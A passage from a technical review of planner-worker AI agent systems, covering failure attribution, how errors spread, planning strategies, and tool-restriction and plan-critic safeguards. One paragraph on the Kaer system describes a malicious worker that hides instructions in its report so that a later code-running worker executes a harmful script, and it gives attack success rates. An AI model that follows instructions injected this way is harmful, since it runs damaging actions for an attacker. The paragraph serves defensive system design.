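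The task matters too. Park and Kwon trained their planner by having it imitate expert subgoals and their worker by reinforcement learning. They then changed the training method for one role at a time. The table shows success rates with Llama 3.1 8B on ALFWorld and on TextCraft, a game in which an agent makes items from recipes and may have to make some of the ingredients first.

| Tasks | Original training (%) | Planner trained by reinforcement learning instead (%) | Worker trained by imitation instead (%) |
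|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar kinds | 57.9 | 56.2 | 49.6 |
| ALFWorld, new kinds | 56.4 | 52.6 | 42.4 |
| TextCraft | 35.6 | 18.0 | 22.5 |

On ALFWorld, changing the worker's training did much more harm than changing the planner's, which fits the small number of failures attributed to subgoals. On TextCraft, changing the planner's training did more harm. The same design can therefore depend more on its planner in one environment than in another. The planner may matter more on TextCraft because its recipes require more steps to be done in the right order.

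Training could explain part of the remaining gap, because the *Multi²* planner had learned from expert subgoals, whereas GPT-4o relied on prompts. The *Multi²* planner also wrote few bad subgoals for new kinds of task, so familiar tasks alone don't explain its low failure count. Park and Kwon did not report how many failures an untrained planner would have caused, so the effect of training on the planner's share of failures is unknown.

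Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the choice of planner matters. In a separate experiment with 679 generated tasks, they kept the same seven workers and changed only the planner model. The success rate ranged from 7.4% with DeepSeek-R1 to 44.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the planner must have caused most of this difference. But the experiment doesn't show what share of failures were the planner's fault, because it didn't also test better workers.

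More reasoning did not make GPT-5 a better planner in these tests. It got 25.1% of individual steps right with high effort and 30.2% with low effort. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a planner's own reasoning takes attention away from its instructions and the workers' reports. All the planners tested date from 2025 or earlier, so these success rates don't apply to the models available in late 2026.

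Where researchers look for failures also affects what they find. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compared 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, where developers report and fix software faults. The papers emphasised planning and reasoning, while the GitHub reports concentrated on tools, execution and infrastructure. Li and colleagues note that this difference may reflect what people notice and report.

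The studies probably disagree largely because each counts a different set of mistakes. None of the three applied another's labels to its own failures, so we can't calculate how much they would still disagree if they used the same labels. The results support paying close attention to planners that must manage a whole run, but they don't show that most failures begin with a bad plan.

### How far an error travels

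An error can pass through several parts of a system before anyone notices it. In 32% of AgentFail's failures, the problem became visible at a different node from the one that caused it. In more than 10% of all failures, the two nodes were separated by over 40% of the workflow's length. About 40% of errors that started in language models or agents appeared elsewhere, as did 45% of those that started in nodes controlling the order of work.

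To study this spread directly, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted faults in a chain of arithmetic steps. Each stage used the result of the previous one, so the researchers could check every value against the correct answer. They introduced one of five faults by changing the prompt at an early stage:

- a tool error
- an ambiguous instruction
- misleading content in the context
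- conflicting outputs from subagents
- an action taken too early

The paper's cascade radius measures how far an error spreads by counting the later stages with wrong results. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 750 runs, with chains of three to seven stages. The table gives the average number of later stages that each fault corrupted.

| Stages in the chain | Tool error | Ambiguous instruction | Each of the other three faults | Average without tool errors |
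|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 | 2.80 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 | 3.63 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.7 | 5 | 4.67 |

When the tool failed visibly, Claude did the calculation itself and passed on the correct value. The other faults could produce a number that looked normal, and every later stage then did correct arithmetic on a wrong input. Errors from ambiguous instructions spread less far on average because Claude sometimes guessed the intended operation.

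Something similar could happen in the refund. If `lookup_order` returns an error, the error shows that the order's date is still missing. But if a worker looks up order 4471 by mistake and reports that "the order is 12 days old", nothing in the report shows that it describes the wrong order. The refund worker may then refund an ineligible order, and the message worker will confirm the refund. In a longer plan, the shop's accounts and stock records could also be wrong.

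The growth in the table is largely a result of the test's design. Each stage depends on the one before, so an uncorrected wrong number must affect more stages in a longer chain. A real plan may have branches that never use the faulty result. Which faults Claude corrected is more informative, but that also depends on the task. Claude can do arithmetic without a calculator, but a worker can't refund a customer without a working tool.

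Chen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan application. Claude recovered from 70% of tool errors instead of 100%, and from 40% of ambiguous instructions instead of 30%. It still never recovered from the other three faults. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed nearly the same pattern on the original arithmetic. Each rate comes from only 30 runs. All the experiments also used one Claude agent working through the stages in turn, so they simulate a planner and workers rather than testing separate agents.

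Retrying alone didn't repair the hidden faults, because the misleading prompt was still there. In another test, the model was allowed to correct the faulty stage. It recovered in 67% of runs when it also received the correct value from the previous stage, but in only 8% without it. Recovery therefore depended mostly on having a trustworthy value to compare with, which a real system may not have.

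Errors also travel from workers back to the planner. Zhu and colleagues measured the planner's uncertainty about which worker to call next. If it gives worker i a probability pᵢ, the uncertainty is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H, the planner's uncertainty about which worker to call, is zero when the planner is certain and about 2.8 bits when seven workers are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues fitted a curve to the changes in H during a run. When they replaced the workers' outputs with correct, clean evidence, the curve's initial swing fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they inserted faulty outputs, it rose to 9.85. Poor reports from workers therefore seem to make the planner's choices less stable, although these numbers are parameters of the fitted curve, not uncertainty in bits. A bad planner decision in a log might then have started with a worker's error.

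The number of failure labels in a failed run is a poor guide to the number of separate causes, because one early error can lead to several others. Sebin and colleagues found an average of 2.6 MAST failure modes per failed run for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 for Kimi K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. In the GPT-OSS-120B runs, a small early mismatch in reasoning often led the agent to depart from its instructions and then from the task.

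### Finding the fault automatically

Reading logs takes so long that researchers have tried to automate it. In the original Who&When tests, the best method for identifying the agent at fault was right in 53.5% of failures, and the best method for finding the exact step was right in 14.2%. The methods used a language model to read the log all at once, step by step, or in successively smaller halves.

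Liao and colleagues improved on this in October 2026 by tracing how information passes between steps. Their method starts at the visible failure and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to it, and also looks for unproductive loops. It selects up to four suspected steps and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. It has explicit rules for distinguishing the agent that wrote a plan from the agent that carried it out, and an ambiguous instruction from a failure to follow a clear one.

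| Who&When runs | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system designed by people | 74.14 | 32.76 |
| 126 runs of automatically designed systems | 66.67 | 50.00 |

These results used GPT-4o as the judge, which did better here than three newer open models. On the Magentic-One runs, the method beat the previous best at finding the faulty step by 3.45 percentage points, or two of 58 runs. It misidentifies that step in two-thirds of these runs, so a developer would still need to check its answers.

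Like the one in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), this method has a model reason about a correction instead of carrying it out. Ma and colleagues tested how much an actual rerun adds. Their software first chose suspected nodes by reading the log and the workflow's configuration, which alone identified the right node in 46.3% of AgentFail's failures. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when the software also replaced each suspected node's output with a corrected one, reran the workflow and selected the earliest correction that led to success.

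Rerunning helps because a step that looks wrong may have had no effect on the result. But someone or something has to supply the correct output, and a bad correction could make the software rule out the node that caused the failure. A rerun also needs a safe copy of the environment, since the shop could not test its refund plan by paying real customers again.

Finding the faulty node doesn't explain what went wrong there. In a separate test, a model identified the root cause in 9.6% of AgentFail's failures without help, 22.8% when told the location, and 45.6% when also given the list of possible causes. In the refund case, a developer who knew the error came from the planner at step 3 might still not know whether the planner had ignored its instructions or had never been told to pass on the rule.

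With longer logs, a judge may also settle on an explanation before it has read the relevant part. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 50 failures with a median log of 286,000 tokens, repeatedly telling a judge to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 score for classifying the cause rose from 0.471 to 0.608, compared with 0.479 when it was only told to reconsider. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction, so the instruction to search did not always account for the gain.

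On the short Who&When logs, the same prompting lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 0.373 to 0.349. Raj and colleagues suggest that the judges had little left to read, so the repeated challenges mainly pushed them to abandon correct answers.

Sometimes neither the planner nor the worker is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a broken software component, a wrong permission or a badly designed task can make a correct action look like a mistake. It recommends changing one part of the system at a time to see whether the failure persists, and recording the failure as unresolved if the evidence can't separate the plausible causes. For example, the shop could give "Return the customer's $60" to several worker models in a test environment. The cause is more likely to be the subtask or the tool descriptions if all the models choose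 `transfer_funds`, and the worker model if only one does.

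## Planning everything first or deciding step by step

Some errors in failed runs may come from the design of planner-worker systems. A planner that writes every subtask before any worker starts has to guess what the workers will find, and it may leave out a rule each time it hands a subtask to a worker. Developers can avoid the guessing by having the system choose one action at a time, and can avoid the handovers by using a single agent, but both alternatives can cause other errors.

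### Guessing ahead and losing the thread

If the planner writes the whole refund plan first, the plan has to work for an order of any age, because the planner hasn't seen the order date. Deciding step by step is easier in this respect, because once `lookup_order` has returned the date, the model only has to decide what to do about an order of that age.

On the other hand, a model that chooses one action at a time can fail to consider the whole task. A step-by-step travel system might book the Rome museum for the early afternoon because tickets are available, and discover only later that the concert starts at 14:00. A planner that considered both bookings together could have put the museum in the morning. Deciding step by step also fills the context with earlier results, and the model may then repeat itself or stop too early.

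### Scores on the same 300 tasks

The *Agent Planning Benchmark* tests both methods. In its main results, GPT-5 scored 74.5% on whole plans and 77.4% on next steps, while GPT-4o scored 19.5% and 57.6%. The two sets contain different tasks, so Sun and colleagues also compared all 12 models on 300 tasks that appear in both. The table gives these paired results for six models, all from 2024 or 2025, and the scores for predicting three actions at once.

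| Model | Whole plan correct (%) | Next action correct (%) | Next three actions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 86.3 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.3 | 87.0 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.3 | 77.7 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.7 | 73.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 15.7 | 68.7 | 32.7 |

All 12 models did better at choosing the next action than at writing a whole plan, by an average of 33.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 23.1 to 44.7). The gap was much smaller for the strongest models, at 7.3 points for GPT-5 compared with 46.0 for GPT-4o.

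These scores don't show that a step-wise agent would complete more tasks. In the step-wise test, the model receives a correct record of the run so far and predicts one action. A real agent has to make every choice itself, and its earlier mistakes can affect later steps. If GPT-5 had an independent 87.3% chance of getting each step right, only 26% of its ten-step runs would be free of mistakes. It could recover from some mistakes, but the test doesn't measure recovery.

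The grader is also stricter with next actions than with whole plans, because it counts any next action that might fail as an error. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all scored higher on whole plans than on the next three actions, although a whole plan usually contains many more steps.

The step-wise results provide some evidence that models lose sight of the task. GPT-4o chose the next action correctly in 77.0% of cases early in a run, 73.7% in the middle and 67.7% late on. Its rate of trying to finish too soon rose from 0.7% to 8.0%. GPT-5 improved from 77.7% early to 87.3% in the middle, then fell to 81.7% late, so earlier results seem to have helped it at first. The late choices may also have been inherently harder.

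Sun and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Qwen3VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 complete tasks in each of two simulated environments, with and without a plan written in advance. Writing a plan first improved the average score in five of the six comparisons. The largest gain was on τ²-bench, where Qwen3VL-235B's score rose from 0.47 to 0.58, and the only loss was 1.6 points out of 100. Most of the changes were small, but there was no sign that having a plan generally harms these models, even when many of the plans are faulty.

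### Full plans revised only on failure

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) ran both methods to the end of each task. The tasks were questions that a model answers by querying a database or searching Wikipedia, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One plan for this question is to find Google and Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent company, and compare how many employees the two companies have.

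Let q be the question, π the model, aₜ the tool call at step t and oₜ its result. The methods differ in what the model has seen when it chooses:

- Whole plan: (a₁, …, a_T) ~ π(q)
- Step-wise: aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Otani and colleagues let the whole-plan system revise its plan only when a tool call failed, for example by returning no valid result. If step k fails, the model writes a new plan from π(q, a₁, o₁, …, a_k, o_k). It then has the same kind of information as a step-wise model, but the system has not had to call the model before each earlier step.

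They tested four models on five sets of questions, three times each. The two methods were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The table includes the largest difference in each direction on two of the sets, and some more typical results.

| Questions | Model | Whole plan, revised on failure (%) | Step-wise (%) | Input tokens, step-wise ÷ whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
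| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-5-mini | 90.1 | 91.2 | 4.6 |
| KQA Pro (database) | Gemini 3 Flash | 90.8 | 87.0 | 4.7 |
| GrailQA (database) | GPT-5-mini | 80.4 | 78.2 | 2.3 |
| GrailQA (database) | Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | GPT-5-mini | 60.5 | 59.3 | 1.8 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | Qwen3-235B | 51.7 | 61.5 | 1.4 |

Step-wise planning typically used two to three times as many tokens as planning everything first, because the model had to process the tool descriptions and earlier results again before each call. The saving from planning first was largest on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools.

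Longer chains of dependent calls made both methods less accurate, usually by about the same amount. The researchers also made the tools stricter, for instance by requiring the exact name of a database field. Deciding step by step showed no consistent advantage with the stricter tools, even though it lets the model see each error immediately.

Gemini 3 Flash repeated an identical tool call in 29.3% of GrailQA tasks when it worked step by step, compared with 1.9% when it used whole plans. In one step-by-step run with a weaker search tool, it tried to find out whether the film director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. After several failed searches, it entered the same query again. With a whole plan, it reworded the search and moved on to the other director in the question. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to plan all the remaining work discourages a model from repeating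 a failed action.

Repeated calls don't fully explain the differences in accuracy. On HotpotQA, GPT-5-mini repeated a call in 39.5% of step-wise tasks and 6.3% of whole-plan tasks, but its accuracy was almost the same with both methods.

### Why the two results are compatible

Sun and colleagues gave each model one attempt at a whole plan, with no chance to revise it, whereas Otani and colleagues let models replace a plan after a failure. In one of the step-wise tests, the model chose a single action after a correct history, while in the other it had to complete the task despite its own mistakes. A model can therefore be better at choosing the next action than at writing a perfect plan, yet answer just as many questions with a plan it can revise as it does by deciding step by step.

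Otani and colleagues argue that whole plans seemed fragile in earlier research because the systems had no way to recover. This is plausible, but their main comparison doesn't test it directly, because every whole-plan system in it could replan.

The tasks also favour revision. A failed database search changes nothing and usually produces an obvious error, so the system can try again. Mistakes are harder to recover from in the refund example. If the plan omits the date check, `issue_refund` still succeeds on a 45-day-old order, and a harness that replans only after a failed call will not replan. For actions like this, the system would have to check the result of `lookup_order` against the rule before issuing the refund, even if the lookup succeeded. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined data tasks and say that step-wise planning may still be better for exploratory ones.

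### Dividing a subtask only when its inputs arrive

A planner can also write an outline first and fill in the details later. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system of this kind. HTN stands for hierarchical task network, an older planning method that divides a task into a tree of smaller ones. The system's planner also records which subtasks need results from others.

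A subtask v becomes ready under this rule:

Ready(v) ⇔ v has no children, v is pending, and every u in Pred(v) is completed

Pred(v) is the set of subtasks whose results subtask v needs. When v is ready, the planner reads those results and either divides v further or sends it for execution. A second model manages the workers for that subtask and can assign follow-up work as their reports arrive. Once all the parts of a larger subtask finish, the planner combines their results. If the tree as a whole isn't working, the planner can build a new one using the evidence collected so far.

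One test question required the system to identify an author who had worked on a 1993 supplement for a role-playing game and written a children's book in 2015. The planner waited for a worker to find the supplement's four authors, then wrote a subtask to check which of them had written such a book. A version that divided the whole question into subtasks at the start couldn't name the authors in its plan, so it searched separately for children's authors with role-playing credits and then compared the two lists. Both versions found the answer, but the one that waited executed four subtasks instead of five.

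In a comparison on 200 difficult web-research questions, waiting made a small difference to accuracy:

| | Waits for results before dividing | Divides everything at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Median number of worker calls | 14 | 16 |
| Median time | 25 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Questions on which the planner rebuilt the tree | 17.5% | 22.5% |

The accuracy gap is only three questions, which could easily be chance. The planner divided a subtask after receiving its inputs on only 57 of the 200 questions, so the method could not have helped on most of them. The savings in time and worker calls are better evidence for the method. Removing the ability to rebuild the tree had a slightly larger effect on accuracy, lowering it to 89.5%, which fits Otani and colleagues' emphasis on recovery.

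For the refund, the planner would have the order's date before it writes the refund subtask with this method. The readiness rule has a weakness here, because subtasks that ended without an answer also count as "completed". If the lookup worker reports that it could not find the date, the refund subtask still becomes ready, and the planner has to detect that the date is missing.

### How finely to divide the work

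HTN-Orchestrate also provides evidence for using several workers. On the full web-research benchmark, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 89.7%, compared with 87.3% for a simpler team of agents and 80.3% and 73.9% for two single-agent systems. On a set of physics research problems, HTN-Orchestrate again scored highest, at 46.0, but the simpler team scored 35.8, below the better single agent's 39.9. Some of the gains on web research may come from doing more work, since HTN-Orchestrate made an average of 21 worker calls even on questions it answered correctly.

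In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) tried to isolate the effect of dividing a task among workers. The task was to determine the value-added tax on a sale between European countries, which involves five subtasks: classifying the goods, identifying the country whose tax applies, finding the rate, checking for exemptions, and deciding whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos kept the subtasks, tools and model the same and changed only how many workers shared the subtasks. Each arrangement handled 40 invented cases five times.

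| Workers | Division of the five subtasks | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All together | 72.0 |
| 2 | Goods and country; rate, exemption and who pays | 83.0 |
| 3 | Goods; country; rate, exemption and who pays | 83.0 |
| 5 | One each | 77.0 |

Systems with two or three workers did best, but their lead over those with five was too small to meet the standard Santos had set before the experiment. The single worker tended to make its first mistake when identifying the country, while systems with five workers tended to make theirs at the last decision, which depends on all the others.

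Extra computation may explain part of the benefit. When Santos gave an ordinary single agent a token budget similar to the two-worker system's, the agent scored 6.5 points lower, but the confidence interval for the difference included zero. In another test, the one-worker system had to restart after an interruption, and its accuracy rose 16 points above its normal level. That would put it at 88%, higher than any of the divided systems without interruptions, so a second attempt may help as much as dividing the work better.

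Santos inserted a false record that looked plausible and had the right format. It lowered accuracy in every arrangement, most of all where the work was most divided. A worker that sees only its own part has less information to help it recognise a false result from another worker.

The experiment doesn't test planners, because ordinary code assigned the subtasks in a fixed order. No model had the chance to write a bad subtask or leave out a rule, as the shop's planner might.

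### When one agent is enough

Some agent developers now advise against using many agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends merging many planners, request routers and specialist subagents into one main agent, which loads tools and "skills" (written instructions for particular kinds of work) only when it needs them. In Anthropic's comparisons at several companies, this design frequently produced better results than a team of subagents or a single prompt containing everything, often at lower cost and with less delay.

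Anthropic says that companies often give each department its own subagent, so the system copies the organisation chart. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of Anthropic's advice, lists five typical problems in large organisations, including that details get lost at each handover and that each team tests its own subtask while nobody measures the overall result. One customer reported roughly double the speed after dropping this structure. The customers are unnamed, and Anthropic chose to write about deployments that had benefited, so the advice doesn't show how often a single agent would be better.

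Graham Neubig of OpenHands, which makes an open-source programming agent, made a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, written when GPT-4o was a leading model. Neubig gives the example of a worker that has to verify a repair to a program. To do so properly, it may need to search for the faulty files, but the developer has given the search tool only to another worker. Neubig suggests combining the workers' prompts and tools in one agent, but acknowledges that long prompts cost more and can distract a model. In the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, for instance, adding irrelevant tools made whole plans much worse but had less effect on next steps.

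Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, has partly changed its position on multi-agent systems. Its *Don't Build Multi-Agents* warned that subagents make conflicting assumptions when they can't see one another's work, as the workers who booked the day in Rome did. Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported success with systems in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. Yan still sees little use of agents that write in parallel, although Cursor's workers do this on separate copies of the code.

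Anthropic and Neubig both keep a place for several agents. Anthropic recommends subagents in these cases:

- A single agent measurably gets worse as its context fills up.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent struggles to choose the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

Neubig would use separate agents when one has access to privileged information, or when they act for different people. For example, a customer's agent and the shop's agent should be separate because the customer and the shop may disagree about whether a refund is due.

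The refund needs about three tool calls and meets none of Anthropic's conditions. With a single agent, the rule against `transfer_funds` would be in the same context as the decision to pay, so no planner could fail to pass it on. The agent could still break the rule, and it would have every tool the shop supplied. A separate message worker could be limited to `send_message`.

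## Checking plans and enforcing tool restrictions

No single remedy covers failures A, B and C. The harness can block a forbidden tool call without any information about the task, but finding a missing date check requires comparing the plan with the requirement. Checking the plan can't catch a worker that later reports a refund it never made, because the check happens before the worker acts.

### Three ways to block a call

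The simplest way to keep a worker from using `transfer_funds` is to leave that tool off the worker's list. Each worker can have a different list, so the refund worker might have only `issue_refund` and the message worker only `send_message`. The refund worker could still write a call to `transfer_funds` if the planner named it in the subtask, so the harness also has to check the tool name in each call against the worker's list.

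Settings such as OpenAI's `allowed_tools` instead limit the names that the model can call. One general technique for this is constrained decoding. A model writes a tool's name one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The software sets the probability of any token that could not continue a permitted name to zero and scales up the others. If P(v) is the model's probability for token v, and V is the set of tokens that can continue a permitted name, the new probability is

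P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u) (over u ∈ V) if v ∈ V, and 0 otherwise

Suppose that each tool name is a single token and that the refund worker gives `transfer_funds` a probability of 70%, `issue_refund` 24% and `send_message` 6%. If the software excludes `transfer_funds`, `issue_refund` rises to 80% and `send_message` to 20%. This makes the forbidden call impossible but more than triples the probability of an irrelevant one. In failure C, where `issue_refund` is missing too, all the probability goes to tools that cannot pay anyone. The worker can then avoid an irrelevant call only by answering in text instead of starting a call, which it cannot do if the developer has set the model to call a tool every time.

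The remaining method lets the model write any call and checks the call before running it. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe a strict version in *Kaer*. Kaer is a planner-worker system designed to stay safe even if a worker is malicious. For each subtask, the plan lists the capabilities (named groups of tools and models) that the worker may use. Every call goes through a gateway, a program between the workers and their tools. The gateway forwards a call only if it comes from the worker whose subtask is running and the tool belongs to a capability granted for that subtask. It rejects all other calls, including those a worker makes after finishing.

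The gateway also records a failure when it rejects a call. At the shop, these records would show that workers repeatedly try to call `transfer_funds`, which may mean that a subtask or tool description is badly worded. Constrained decoding produces no such record because the model never completes the forbidden name.

### What enforcement lets through

If the shop enforces its list of three permitted tools, failure A cannot happen. The table shows how the harness handles four calls the refund worker might make, assuming the worker has all three tools.

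| Call | What the harness does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer_funds` | Blocks it | No money moves, and the worker can still use `issue_refund` |
| `issue_refund`, order 12 days old | Runs it | Correct refund |
| `issue_refund`, order 45 days old | Runs it | Refund that breaks the 30-day limit |
| `send_message` | Runs it | A message but no refund |

Blocking a forbidden call may not lead the worker to make the right one. The models tested in CCTU often failed to correct a violation even after detailed feedback.

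Failure B involves only permitted tools, so restricting the tool list does not prevent it. The harness could catch the 45-day-old order by checking its age before running `issue_refund`, but only if a programmer had already written code for that rule.

The irrelevant call to `send_message` passes for the same reason. Giving the refund worker only `issue_refund` would remove that option. Rebalancing the model's attention can reduce irrelevant calls more generally, but developers need access to the model's internals to do this.

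Permissions can also be too broad. Kaer's gateway does not inspect the arguments or results of permitted calls. Mallick and colleagues tested a kind of attack in which a malicious worker hid an instruction in its report to get a later worker, which had permission to run code, to run a harmful script. Two such attacks succeeded in 6% and 7% of trials with GPT-5.6 Sol, but in more than half with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a tool can run any command, the system therefore needs to check the command too.

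If the order in failure C qualifies for a refund, enforcement makes the task impossible, and the system has to report that. Sun and colleagues removed a necessary tool and found that models often fail to report that they can't complete the task.

In Kaer, a worker that cannot finish reports the problem by choosing from a fixed list of failure conditions. One is "capability not granted", for an operation that none of its permitted tools can perform. Another is "constraints unsatisfiable", for when the worker has completed the work and found that no result could meet every condition. The refund worker in failure C would report the first. The planner can then revise the plan or abandon the task. If the system uses up its limited number of repairs, however, the task ends without an output, so the shop would need to add a message telling the employee why.

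### Criticising a plan before it runs

The mistake in Failure B appears in the plan before any money moves, so a second model could find it by comparing the plan with the request. Sun and colleagues tested this kind of criticism on 200 tasks from τ²-bench and 200 from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which a model uses tools during a conversation.

Each of three models wrote a whole plan. Gemini 3 Pro graded it, marked which of the benchmark's six error types it contained and explained the verdict. The planning model then revised its plan once. Sun and colleagues ran the original and revised plans under the same conditions to isolate the effect of the revision. ToolSandbox scores a run from 0 to 100 by its similarity to a reference run, and τ²-bench gives a reward from 0 to 1.

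| Benchmark | Model | Correct plans, before and after criticism (%) | Run score, original plan | Run score, revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5 → 84.5 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3VL-235B | 75.5 → 88.0 | 79.1 | 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5 → 92.0 | 86.0 | 89.4 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0 → 65.5 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3VL-235B | 32.5 → 62.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
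| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0 → 83.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The runs improved in all six comparisons, but by much less than the plans did. On τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct plans almost doubled, while its average reward rose by only 0.07. The models may already have been recovering from some faults in their original plans, and a better plan does not prevent execution errors.

The plan scores may also exaggerate the improvement. Gemini 3 Pro is the benchmark's main grader, and a plan rewritten to meet a grader's objections is likely to score higher with that grader even if it works no better. The run scores are more convincing because they measure what happened when the models carried out the plans.

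Gemini probably had hidden information about the tasks, since Sun and colleagues told it not to leak any. A critic at the shop would lack that advantage and have only the request, the rules and the tool descriptions.

### When criticism makes things worse

Sun and colleagues also had six open models revise either whole plans or their choice of next action in response to criticism. The criticism came from the model itself in one version and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. The team ran both versions with and without definitions of the six error types. The table gives the average change in the percentage of correct answers.

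| Critic | Whole plans (points) | Next actions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without definitions | +3.4 | −7.9 |
| The model itself, with definitions | +21.7 | −5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without definitions | +14.8 | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with definitions | +30.8 | +4.7 |

For whole plans, the definitions helped both critics considerably. When the models criticised their own work, a general request to find mistakes gave them little useful guidance, and one of the six models did worse after it.

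Self-criticism usually made the models' choice of next action worse. InternVL3.5-30B's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 43.3%, even with the definitions. Sun and colleagues call this over-correction. A model choosing its next action has already seen the results of earlier steps and often has the right answer, so further reflection can lead it to drop that answer or invent an alternative. Claude's criticism did not lower any model's score, but Claude is stronger than the six models it criticised, so its comments may have supplied parts of the solution as well as pointing out faults.

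These results favour having a separate model criticise the whole plan over having a worker reconsider every tool call. For the refund, the critic's prompt would need to include the 30-day limit and an instruction to look for the step that checks it. The critic could also look for dependency faults, such as a step that messages the customer without waiting for the refund to succeed.

### PreFlect's list of known errors

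Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, built a plan critic around mistakes that an agent had made before. They constructed its list of errors in three steps:

1. They ran the agent three times on each of a set of question-answering tasks and kept the tasks with both successful and failed runs.
2. A language model compared those runs and described the mistakes that a better plan would have avoided.
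3. A model merged the descriptions into general categories, and the researchers removed any that were too specific.

Three types of error remained. "Insufficient constraint verification" means that a plan finds a possible answer without checking it against every condition in the request. In one task to identify an actor, a failed run settled on Richard Griffiths without this check, while a successful run chose Michael Gambon and confirmed that he met the conditions. "Ineffective tool selection" means that a plan relies on an unsuitable tool, and "shallow content verification" means that it does not examine its sources closely enough.

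Before the agent acts, a model compares the plan with these error types and with examples of runs that avoided or made each mistake. The agent then revises the plan. If it gets stuck during the run, it can write a new plan, which goes through the same check.

Wang and colleagues tested PreFlect on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and reading files. None of the tasks had contributed to the list of errors. These are the results for a single agent using GPT-4.1:

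| Version | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 46.1 |
| Plan check without the list of errors, with replanning | 50.3 |
| Plan check with the list, without PreFlect's replanning | 51.5 |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2 |

The full version solved 20 more tasks than the ordinary agent. Reflexion and Self-Refine, two established methods that critique an agent's work only after it has acted, each reached 49.7%. PreFlect raised the cost of the whole test by about 18%, from $46.31 to $54.48. Each version attempted each task once, so differences of a few tasks could be due to chance.

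A plan check can catch an irrelevant tool that enforcement would allow, as it did in one GAIA run. The agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to retrieve the site's banner image from an internet archive. The critic checking the plan pointed out that the agent's page-reading tool could not retrieve images, and classified the error as ineffective tool selection. The agent read the archived page's source text instead and found the answer.

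Of the errors the critic identified, 65% were insufficient constraint verification and 33% were ineffective tool selection. This is consistent with the *Agent Planning Benchmark*, where constraint violations were the most common fault in whole plans. But the critic flagged 74% of the plans it examined, and some of those plans may have been sound.

Wang and colleagues also added PreFlect to OWL, a multi-agent framework, and the share of GAIA tasks solved rose from 50.3% to 60.6%. At the shop, failure B fits the first error type well because the plan never confirms that the order meets the 30-day limit. A critic with no record of that limit would still approve the plan.

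### Checking results between steps

A good plan can fail if the planner assumes a subtask has succeeded and moves on. *LADDER* (2026), a robot benchmark, measures how often this happens. Most of its workers were robot policies, models that turn camera images and a short instruction into arm movements, so its exact rates may not apply to workers that call software tools.

The benchmark has 145 tasks with one to ten subgoals each, such as putting a carrot on a plate. In the main comparison, the planner wrote all the subgoals at the start. One version of the system moved to the next subgoal after a fixed time, and another moved on when the robot's gripper opened after holding something. Neither checked whether the robot had finished the subgoal. On average, 32.6–43.4% of subgoals failed because these versions moved on too early and never returned to them.

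A third version also waited for the gripper to open, but then used Gemini 3.7 Flash to examine a camera image and had the robot repeat any unfinished subgoal. With this check, only 3.4% of subgoals failed because the robot moved on too early.

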